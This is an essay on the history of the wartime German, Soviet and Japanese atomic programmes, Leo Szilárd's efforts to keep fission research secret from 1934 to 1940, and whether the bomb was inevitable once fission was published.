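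## How did the German, Soviet and Japanese programmes begin?

By the time Einstein signed his letter in August 1939, scientists in Germany had approached their government about uranium at least three times, none of which he mentioned. Soviet and Japanese scientists raised the subject with officials in 1940. All three programmes began much as the American one did, when someone who followed the physics journals spoke to an official, who asked for a study. The German and Soviet programmes each had roughly a thousand people or fewer before Hiroshima, compared with 130,000 in the Manhattan Project. The Japanese programme never grew beyond a few laboratories.

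### Germany: a ministry, an army office and a radium company

In the spring of 1939 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at the University of Göttingen, gave his colleagues a talk about a "uranium machine", or reactor. On 22 April he and Georg Joos, who had heard the talk, told the Reich Ministry of Education that nuclear energy might have military and economic uses. Abraham Esau, a physicist on the ministry's research council, called a meeting for 29 April. The group that met became known as the Uranverein, or Uranium Club.

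On 24 April Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth sent a separate letter to the Army Ordnance Office, which Harteck advised. In the letter, which Plokhy quotes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, they said the new physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to exploit it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others". Szilárd had drawn the same conclusion and was frightened by it. Harteck and Groth named no rival, and their letter reads more like an offer than a warning. The army did not reply until August.

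The other approach came from the Auer company, which extracted radium from ore and had a large amount of uranium left over as waste. In June the physicist Siegfried Flügge published a paper on the technical use of the energy in uranium, and Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's head of research, read it. In July Riehl went to Army Ordnance, which later ordered uranium oxide from the company.

Plokhy traces the German activity to a paper that Joliot's group in Paris published on 22 April, reporting 3.5 neutrons for each one absorbed. Szilárd had tried to persuade Joliot to withhold it. The dates fit Harteck and Groth, who wrote two days later, better than Joos and Hanle, who went to the ministry on the day the paper came out, after Hanle had already given his talk. By then physicists had been discussing fission for three months, and a German reader could see where it might lead without Joliot's figure.

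Little happened over the summer. The education ministry ranked low in the Nazi state, and the army was drafting physicists for the attack on Poland. Many Nazis distrusted theoretical physics as "Jewish physics". The SS had investigated Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist and a Nobel laureate, partly for teaching the work of Jewish scientists. Germany also had no cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, while the United States had several.

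Kurt Diebner, a physicist who advised Army Ordnance, wanted the uranium work for his own office, and in August the army ordered the education ministry's researchers to stop theirs. Esau protested that fission was too recent a discovery to justify this, but the army ignored him. On 16 September, after the war had begun, Diebner brought a group including Hahn, Harteck and Flügge to Berlin. Erich Bagge, who helped him arrange the meeting, recalled that they wanted to settle whether anyone could produce nuclear energy at all. A negative answer would be just as useful to them, because it would mean the enemy could not produce it either.

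Heisenberg and Weizsäcker joined at a second meeting soon afterwards. Einstein had cited Weizsäcker's presence in Berlin to Roosevelt as a clue to German interest in uranium, but Weizsäcker seems to have joined the Uranverein only after Einstein signed the letter. Einstein was right about the interest but had pointed to the wrong people. The army drafted Joos and Hanle, who had started the work, into other research, so they had no part in what followed.

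Heisenberg later gave a different reason for the government's change of heart. He wrote after the war that news of American military funding for atomic research had reached Germany almost as the fighting started. Plokhy cannot tell what news he meant, and the American government had not yet funded any such research. German readers could have seen newspaper stories such as the one in the *New York Times* of 30 April 1939, which warned that a little uranium could wreck New York. But Heisenberg had an obvious interest, after Germany's defeat, in presenting the German work as a response to somebody else's. The dated letters of 1939 are better evidence, and their known contents do not mention an American bomb.

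The German army's programme was under way at several universities by October 1939, when Roosevelt first heard Einstein's warning. By Plokhy's account, Heisenberg calculated that December that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235. Three months later, Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a pound would be enough. Early in 1942, the German army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war.

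### The Soviet Union: a newspaper clipping

The American journalist William Laurence was as worried as Szilárd about a Nazi bomb. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* published his article about uranium-235 on its front page. He reported that Germany had ordered every scientist in the field to work only on uranium. This was untrue, as the reassignment of Joos and Hanle shows. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, read the article and posted it to his father in the Soviet Union.

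The mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had led the first search for uranium in the Russian Empire and founded the Radium Institute in Leningrad. He and Vitaly Khlopin, his successor as director, wrote to the Academy of Sciences urging a programme of uranium exploration. In July they wrote to Nikolai Bulganin, a deputy premier, asking the government to fund a new cyclotron and work on separating isotopes. On 30 July the Academy set up a Uranium Commission, chaired by Khlopin, with Vernadsky and the physicist Abram Ioffe as his deputies. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists the commission's tasks as planning uranium research at the Academy's institutes, developing ways of separating isotopes, and coordinating the work.

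Soviet physicists had started on the science without Laurence's article. Plokhy treats the article as the trigger of the Soviet project, which is fair only for the commission. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton were already publishing on the conditions for a chain reaction. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a student of the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov, had found with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Zeldovich and Khariton calculated the critical mass of a bomb as 10 kilograms in 1941. Their figure was close to the MAUD Committee's 11 kilograms. They had used a method that Peierls published before he and Frisch wrote their secret memorandum. Germany invaded before they could publish the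 result.

Two young physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, went further than Vernadsky and proposed a bomb. In October 1940 they sent the Defence Commissariat's inventions office a design for a uranium vessel divided by walls that neutrons could not cross. Each compartment would hold less than a critical mass, and an explosion would remove the walls. They wrote that a bomb big enough to destroy London or Berlin would pose no problem, although the Soviet Union then had a pact with Germany. The commissariat's experts rejected the idea in January 1941. The following month Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, appealed to Marshal Timoshenko to organise military work on atomic energy. The commissariat's chemical defence office asked Khlopin for his opinion. In a secret reply that April, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute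 of the Academy of Sciences*, Khlopin (1941) called nuclear energy "a more or less distant aim", as quoted by Plokhy. He had signed Vernadsky's appeals for research in 1940, but nine months later he advised against a bomb. The inventions office gave Maslov and Shpinel their certificates after the United States had exploded an atomic bomb.

Soviet uranium research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines. Flyorov volunteered, and the air force began training him as an engineer for bombers.

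### Flyorov's letter and the spies

Flyorov got leave to give a seminar in Kazan, where the Leningrad physicists had moved, and argued there for resuming work on uranium. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb but received no answer. He also noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that a secret project was under way. American physicists were by then withholding their results to keep them from the Germans.

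In April 1942 Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of neglecting the work at home. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though in the popular version he read it and immediately called physicists back from the front to build a bomb. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that the letter would have made a difference on its own.

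The Soviet government had much better information than Flyorov did. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, almost certainly supplied the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941, but the government did not act on it for months. Holloway explains the delay partly by the German advance on Moscow, during which a weapon that might be ready in three years was not urgent, and partly by the suspicion of Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, that the British had planted the report. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, gives Beria a different motive, a fear of damaging relations with Britain. An official under Beria had proposed asking leading physicists to assess the reports, but Beria did not act on the proposal.

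Zhang's chronology suggests that the British material did not prompt Stalin's decision. Beria had a report for Stalin drafted in March 1942 but sent it only on 6 October, a week after Stalin had ordered the work to begin. Military intelligence consulted the Academy of Sciences that spring but showed it little. The Academy, the country's most senior scientific body, replied that it had no information on foreign research and thought a military use of nuclear energy unlikely during the war. Its advice was the opposite of Flyorov's.

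The information that reached Stalin was about Germany. In the spring of 1942 Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the Soviet war effort, obtained a notebook taken from a captured German general. It contained calculations for an atomic bomb, and Kaftanov told Stalin. That autumn, Zhang writes, he also received a letter arguing that the West had begun work on a bomb. Zhang gives the writer's name as "G. N. Krylov", apparently a mistake for Flyorov. Kaftanov and Ioffe drafted an order, which went to Stalin on 27 September, and he signed it the next day. Holloway agrees that news of German work reached Stalin by a separate route and that Ioffe wrote the draft.

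If this is right, Flyorov's letter probably helped to persuade Kaftanov, who already had the notebook, but it did not start the programme by itself. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the Kremlin's interest to secret reports about Britain and the United States, while Peierls credits both the MAUD report and news from Germany. They may be partly right, because Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, supported the order and seems to have known something of the foreign projects. But the British material mattered more once the programme existed and a physicist could read it.

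The order was cautious. The Wilson Center's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) gives the full text, though its title wrongly calls the Soviet committee Ukrainian. Stalin instructed the Academy to resume research on fission and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. He also wanted a special laboratory, small quantities of uranium-235 for experiments, and a centrifuge designed by Fritz Lange, a German refugee who had taught Maslov and Shpinel.

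Ioffe declined to lead the work because of his age and recommended two younger men, one of them Kurchatov. Molotov recalled asking Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had worked for years in Cambridge, who told him that the bomb was a weapon for the future and not for this war. Molotov then met Kurchatov, liked him, and on 27 November 1942 had him read the intelligence. Kurchatov was impressed by the British report and thought a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had believed. He recommended a large expansion of the work. He was formally appointed on 11 February 1943.

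Kurchatov did not get the expansion. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, he started with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles. His laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. That September he wrote to Beria about the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and complained that the Soviet effort was still unsatisfactory. In May 1945 he and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people.

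Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also records. On 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee under Beria. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

### Japan: a conversation on a train

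Yoshio Nishina, who ran a nuclear laboratory at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo, had studied under Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, as Heisenberg had. He built Japan's first cyclotron in 1936 and a larger one the next year, so he was better equipped than any physicist in Germany. He understood that fission might have military uses but did not write to the government about it. In the early summer of 1940 he happened to share a train journey with Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, director of the army air force's technical research institute, and they talked about recent physics.

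Yasuda became interested and ordered a subordinate, Lieutenant Colonel Tatsusaburo Suzuki, to find out whether Japan could start a uranium project. Suzuki's twenty-page report of October 1940 concluded that Japan had access to enough uranium, at home and overseas, for a bomb. Yasuda circulated it within the government without classifying it, and did nothing more for six months. In April 1941 the army asked RIKEN for a proper study, and the task went to Nishina. Plokhy thinks Japan moved slowly because it had no lobby of frightened or ambitious scientists and its government did not expect an enemy to have a bomb.

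The navy started separately. Captain Yoji Ito of its technical research institute first looked at fission as a source of power. In July 1942 the navy convened a committee of physicists, chaired by Nishina, which met ten times up to March 1943. The members concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would find it hard to use atomic energy in time to affect the war. The navy then turned to radar.

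The committee was right about Japan but wrong about the United States. Its members had to guess what the richest of Japan's enemies could do, and they had no equivalent of the MAUD report to check their guess against. Their conclusion also suited the navy, which needed radar immediately.

The army continued anyway and paid Nishina to separate uranium-235. He used thermal diffusion, the hot-and-cold-wall method that Frisch and Peierls had proposed in 1940. The uranium gas he needed was scarce and corroded the copper tube. By February 1945 his team had a little material, but cyclotron tests showed that it was not uranium-235. The following month an American firebombing raid on Tokyo destroyed the building that held the separator. A second naval group, under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto, took up the centrifuge method in 1943 but only completed a design.

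Nishina apparently saw no chance of a Japanese bomb before the war ended, but an army contract brought money for his cyclotron and kept his young researchers out of the fighting. The government therefore could not learn much about the prospects for a bomb from its scientists' willingness to take the money.

### The warnings compared

The table includes proposals and official studies as well as warning letters, because in several countries these also brought fission to the government's attention.

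| Date | Author | Recipient | Enemy named? | First response | Result by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Joos and Hanle | German education ministry | None known | Uranverein met within a week | Army took over the work; no working reactor |
| April 1939 | Harteck and Groth | German Army Ordnance | No | No reply until August | Programme of about 1,000 people; no bomb |
| August 1939 | Einstein and Szilárd | Roosevelt | Germany | Uranium Committee and $6,000 | Small head start for the reactor work behind the Nagasaki bomb |
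| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | British government | Germany | MAUD Committee | Basis of the MAUD report |
| June–July 1940 | Vernadsky and Khlopin | Soviet Academy, then Bulganin | None known | Uranium Commission | Work stopped in June 1941 |
| October 1940 | Maslov and Shpinel | Soviet Defence Commissariat | No rival bomb; London and Berlin as examples of targets | Rejected twice in 1941 | None |
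| October 1940 | Suzuki | General Yasuda | No | Further study, April 1941 | No uranium-235 separated |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | British government, then Bush | Germany | Approval by Churchill, then Roosevelt's decision of October 1941 | Manhattan Project; two bombs used |
| April 1942 | Flyorov | Stalin | The West | None known | Small laboratory under Kurchatov |

Whether a letter of warning named an enemy made less difference than one might expect. Harteck and Groth named nobody, yet the German army had a research programme running before the Uranium Committee had spent any money. Flyorov named the West, but nobody in the Kremlin may ever have read his letter. Nor was a letter necessary, since Japan had a programme without any scientist writing one.

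Money and industry explain more. The United States could pay to try several methods at once, while Britain, which had the best case for a bomb in 1941, could not afford even one alone. Raw materials were a smaller obstacle for Germany, which by 1940 controlled the Czech uranium mines, more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate in Belgium and the heavy-water plant in Norway. The lack of uranium was a serious obstacle for the Soviet Union, which in August 1945 still did not know where it would get its supply.

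The state of the war also limited the atomic programmes. Roosevelt made his October 1941 decision while the United States was at peace and out of reach of enemy bombers. The MAUD report reached Moscow that month, while the Soviet government was trying to save the city.

Even so, a rich and safe country did very little until its officials believed that a bomb would work and be ready in time. The best evidence is the American record before the MAUD report. Belief alone was not enough. Kurchatov was convinced in November 1942 but still had only about 100 people two years later. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that the bomb worked and that a rival had it, and he put hundreds of thousands of workers on the project even though his country had lost some 26 million people.

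These comparisons within one country are more informative than those between countries, but other things were also changing. The United States was moving towards war in 1941, and the end of the war in 1945 freed Soviet workers and factories. Causes are even harder to separate between countries, because the United States, the only country with a bomb by August 1945, was also the richest and the safest, and had received Britain's MAUD report. The programmes also influenced one another. Soviet physicists used Peierls's published method, the MAUD report also went to Moscow, and Vernadsky acted on an American newspaper story about Germany. Because the five governments borrowed from one another, their programmes cannot be used to estimate how often a warning of this kind leads to a weapon.

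## Could the physicists have kept quiet instead?

Szilárd tried secrecy before he tried to warn Washington. From 1934 he kept his own ideas about chain reactions secret, and in early 1939 he and his friends asked physicists in four countries to stop publishing results on uranium. That attempt failed within weeks. A second one, in 1940, lasted in the United States for the rest of the war. In both years the physicists meant to continue the research and share it privately, so that only Germany and the other dictatorships would be left out.

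### The secret patent

In September 1933 Szilárd, a refugee newly arrived in London, read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had called the industrial use of atomic energy "moonshine". Szilárd recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was thinking about this on a walk when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As the light changed, he realised that a large enough amount of an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities of the world, so he could guess that his idea might lead to such weapons.

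Szilárd began applying for patents in March 1934, before anyone had discovered fission. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein describes the patent on chain reactions as a conditional claim, because Szilárd did not know which element would sustain such a reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and his specification relied partly on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons.

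A patent normally makes an invention public. In Britain at that time, Szilárd could keep his patent secret only by assigning it to the government. He explained his ideas to the War Office's research department at Woolwich in September 1935, but the next month Coombes (1935) wrote on the War Office's behalf that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, with the help of a letter from Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford. Szilárd had warned the Admiralty of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and of foreign powers that might use them, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

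Historians disagree about what Szilárd hoped to gain. He said that he did not want the idea to become public. Wellerstein thinks he wanted official attention, because a secret military patent had to pass through offices where technical people would read it closely and might then pay for research. He doubts that Szilárd expected a patent to hinder the Germans. In *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, Weart adds that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work. Szilárd's letters support this. In May 1936 he told Rutherford that he did not consider the patents his property, and suggested that James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Joliot and Fermi might decide what to do with them. Joliot and Fermi were the two men he most needed to persuade three years later.

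In 1935 Szilárd also proposed a wider agreement to Lindemann, under which physicists would share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that action would seem premature to most people until it was too late. British physicists found secrecy alien to science, and some suspected that he was after money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. By the end of 1938 Szilárd had given up on the idea too, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal.

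The Admiralty kept Szilárd's patent out of print until 1949, but it contained little that a German physicist could have used. A successful search for the right element would have been far more dangerous. Hargittai reports in *Leo Szilard* that Szilárd was later glad he had not started the search in Britain, because Germany might then have built a bomb first.

### The attempt of early 1939

The discovery of fission made the idea of a neutron chain reaction much harder to hide. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of one before then, Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Once the news was out, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer in California each thought of it within about a week. Szilárd had meant to reach Fermi and Joliot first, but he spent a week or more in bed with a fever, and in the meantime Fermi talked about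 the possibility at a private meeting in Washington.

Szilárd asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the subject should be kept secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilárd and Rabi went to ask him why, and he called a ten percent chance remote. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said he was writing only to explain a cable he might send later, if the New York physicists agreed on anything. No cable came. Two days after Szilárd's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the idea had been dropped, and on 18 March *Nature* printed their finding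 that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

The Columbia physicists had submitted their own papers two days earlier, just after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Teller then met Fermi in Washington and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to wait. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which the chain reaction depended. He also thought that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, since the Americans could read his work while he could not read theirs. The physicists left the decision to Pegram, the head of the department.

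While Pegram hesitated, Szilárd's friends drew up a scheme. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts instead. Cockcroft and another leading British physicist, Patrick Blackett, promised their support, as did Tuve's laboratory in Washington. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could keep an important result from military experts. But he went along with the plan and drafted a letter telling his institute to hold back its results, though he apparently did not post it at once.

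Joliot's team in France refused to keep their results secret. They expected a bomb to take many years, if it ever came, and they were right about the kind physicists then imagined, which would use tons of natural uranium. They thought industrial power was much closer and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first. Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues did not believe that every laboratory would keep a promise of secrecy, or that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

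A journalist's mistake also hurt the proposal for secrecy. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced what the French had found. In fact, the laboratory had seen only the neutrons that fission fragments give off some seconds later, which are too few to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilárd explained the mistake, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

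Pegram then released the Columbia papers, and the *Physical Review* printed them on 15 April. According to Szilárd, Pegram's decision rested on a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilárd had told Goldhaber in confidence, and the scheme depended on sharing results privately in this way.

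The second French paper, on 22 April, put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four. Within two days, the German physicists Joos and Hanle had approached their education ministry, and Harteck and Groth had approached the army. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper is more likely to have prompted Harteck and Groth than Joos and Hanle. If Joliot had agreed to the pact, it might have delayed the German letters, but it is hard to believe it would have prevented them for long once fission itself was public knowledge.

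### The ban of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American and Soviet physicists continued. Szilárd wanted Briggs's Uranium Committee to impose secrecy, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists for losing the chance to make a name for themselves. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended one of its meetings as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

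Szilárd also used publication as a threat. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a chain reaction in graphite and uranium, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He then arranged with Einstein to tell the government that the paper would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action themselves. Weart believes publication would have greatly stimulated reactor research in other countries. Szilárd was prepared to take that risk to get the American work moving.

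Szilárd tried to keep two more results secret that spring. The first was the Columbia measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep it secret, but this time Pegram took Szilárd's side. The second came at the end of May from Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, who had worked out how a reactor would make the element later called plutonium. Szilárd wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official policy when there was none, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

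On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. When the Berkeley laboratory discovered plutonium that winter, the details stayed unpublished until after the war (Inference, 2021).

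Breit's plan had advantages that Szilárd's lacked. Breit held a position in a respected institution, and he needed the consent of a few editors instead of every laboratory. France was falling as he wrote, and Lawrence told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit did not need foreign laboratories to agree, because those in the countries at war had already stopped publishing. Wellerstein told Grace that this system of review grew by stages into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set it up had expected it to be temporary.

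### Graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium has so few neutrons to spare that its moderator must absorb almost none. Pure graphite is good enough, but small impurities can ruin it. The worst is boron, which captures slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon does, atom for atom, so five boron atoms per million double the absorption. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Americans identified boron as a key impurity and worked with their graphite suppliers to deal with it.

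In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe and his colleague Jensen reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, an error probably caused by impurities in their sample. The Germans abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, which came from a plant in Norway and was always in short supply. They did not know that physicists at Columbia had measured a much lower absorption eight months earlier. The British made the same mistake, and the Americans corrected them.

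Weart writes that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord calls the error a surprisingly important stumbling block, because a laboratory that has ruled out a material has little reason to test it again. But he reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. German physicists would probably have paid more attention to a measurement by Fermi.

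Heavy water was also a workable choice, and a reactor that used it needed only one or two tons of uranium, compared with about 50 for graphite. The Germans also lost time by mostly arranging their uranium in layers. They first tried the more efficient lattice, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator, in February 1945. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilárd by Katja Grace, concludes that his secrecy probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems the safer judgement, because although the Germans might have built a reactor during the war with the Columbia figure, they would still have needed plants to extract plutonium and a way to make it explode.

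### When silence can work

Silence requires everyone who has the result to agree, and in 1939 few people had it. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were running experiments of this kind in mid-March. An agreement between the two might have kept the neutron results secret for a while. But both Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, so they saw no point in holding back. They were not far wrong, since on 23 March Cockcroft cabled Pegram from Cambridge with his own measurement.

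The next question is how soon someone else will find the same thing. The table, based mainly on Ord, shows how much this varied.

| Result | First reached | Reached by others |
|---|---|---|
| Fission might allow a chain reaction | January 1939 | Several physicists, within about a week |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939, Paris and Columbia | Cambridge, the same month |
| A uranium-235 bomb needs fast neutrons | March 1940, Frisch and Peierls | Soviet physicists independently; Americans told by the British in 1941; apparently never in Germany |
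| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | May 1940, Columbia | Soviet physicists in 1940; British told by the Americans; never in Germany |
| Reactors can make material for a bomb | May 1940, Turner | Germany in July 1940; Britain in early 1941; Soviet Union through spies in 1943 |

Turner's silence gained at most two months, and the Berkeley letter may have helped the Germans. The secrets about carbon and fast neutrons lasted because other physicists had made a mistake or overlooked something. Szilárd could not have foreseen this, because Bothe had not yet made his error when Szilárd asked Fermi to hide the carbon figure. Secrecy became harder after the war, once the government had published Smyth's history. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used it to work out things it had omitted, according to Physics Today (2012).

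Silence can also reveal that there is something to hide. Szilárd could not ask Joliot for secrecy without telling him that physicists in New York were thinking about bombs, and Wellerstein believes that the campaign primed other physicists to think about weapons. In 1942 Flyorov worked out from the absence of fission papers that the Americans had a secret project, and Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. The first printing of Smyth's history mentioned that a reactor's waste products can poison it by absorbing neutrons, and the censors cut the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

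## Was the bomb inevitable once fission was published?

Secrecy might have delayed a few results by months or years, but the research would have continued, so perhaps the bomb would have been built whatever Szilárd and his friends did. Many physicists and historians have called it inevitable. They may mean that somebody was bound to see that fission could make a bomb, that some state was bound to build one eventually, or that one was bound to exist by 1945. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence is weaker for each than for the one before it.

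### Seeing that a bomb was possible

After the war Ernest Lawrence wrote that Philip Abelson, a young physicist in his Berkeley laboratory, had come close to discovering fission. If the Germans had not published, Lawrence claimed, "we would have found it within a few weeks". Wellerstein quotes the passage in a discussion below his essay on Einstein and agrees that somebody else would probably have found fission soon. Richard Rhodes, who wrote a well-known history of the bomb, thinks so too, and in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview* he names Berkeley, Paris and Cambridge as the likely places. Glenn Seaborg, who later helped discover plutonium at Berkeley, told Rhodes that he had spent three days in a "blue funk" over missing it.

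Lawrence was arguing against secrecy in science, so the story of a near miss helped his case, and people who have just heard an answer often feel that they almost had it. Physicists had been splitting uranium without realising it since 1934. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. The estimate of a few weeks may be right for the winter of 1938–39, but good laboratories had already missed fission for four years. If one of them had recognised it in 1934, governments would have had five years of peace to think about it instead of eight months.

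The evidence for what happened after publication is much better, because the letters and papers are dated. Physicists in several countries saw the possibility of a bomb within months, and most of them had told officials by the summer of 1940. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway counts four governments that made decisions about a bomb during the war. The United States and Britain decided to build one, the Soviet Union decided to find out whether it could, and Germany decided not to go ahead. He rejects the idea that other countries became interested only after the Americans had succeeded.

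The public could read about atomic bombs too. In *Hiroshima Day*, published in The Nation, Daniel Ellsberg, later a nuclear war planner and then a campaigner against nuclear weapons, recalls that several popular magazines ran articles on uranium-235 bombs during the war. The writers drew on work that physicists had published freely in 1939 and 1940, not on leaks from the Manhattan Project. A teacher who had read one of the articles discussed the idea with Ellsberg's class.

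The vague idea of a uranium bomb followed from fission almost at once. It was harder to work out how to make one small enough to carry, and this was the calculation that persuaded governments to pay for a bomb. As far as historians know, only physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union worked it out for themselves, and the Soviet calculation relied on Peierls's published paper. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

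### Building one eventually

Today in Science History's *Sir James Chadwick* reprints the recollection of Chadwick, a member of the MAUD Committee, that he realized in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", and had to start taking sleeping pills. The Nuclear Museum attributes the same conclusion to the whole committee. Chadwick had good grounds for thinking a bomb possible, since his own laboratory was measuring how readily uranium-235 splits. His belief that one was inevitable also depended on the war. He knew that German physicists could do the calculation, and he could expect any government at war that saw it to act.

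Niels Bohr said in 1939 that a bomb could never be built "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory", and when he saw the Manhattan Project he joked that he had been right. The project did need enormous factories, but by Ord's figures it took only about 0.4 percent of American output, 0.2 percent of the workforce and 0.02 percent of the land at its peak.

Rhodes argues that the bomb was inevitable because of the way science works. Scientists publish to earn recognition, and each discovery helps others make the next one, so he calls it ignorant to suppose that physicists could have agreed to forget about fission. This explains well why knowledge of fission spread, but building a bomb also required industrial resources. Rhodes himself attributes Japan's failure to the resources required, because enriching uranium would have taken about a third of the country's electricity and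 more copper than it produced in a year. The United States was also short of copper, but the Treasury lent the project about 15,000 tons of silver to use instead.

Five major powers worked on fission during the war, but only the United States finished a bomb. Lack of money does not explain all of the failures, since by Ord's account Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. A government had to commit the money before it knew whether a bomb would work, how much it would cost or whether it would be ready in time. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losers pay what they bid.

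The United States showed in August 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built, which removed much of the risk of failure for every state that built one later. Those later programmes are therefore poor evidence that another state would have taken that risk if the United States had not.

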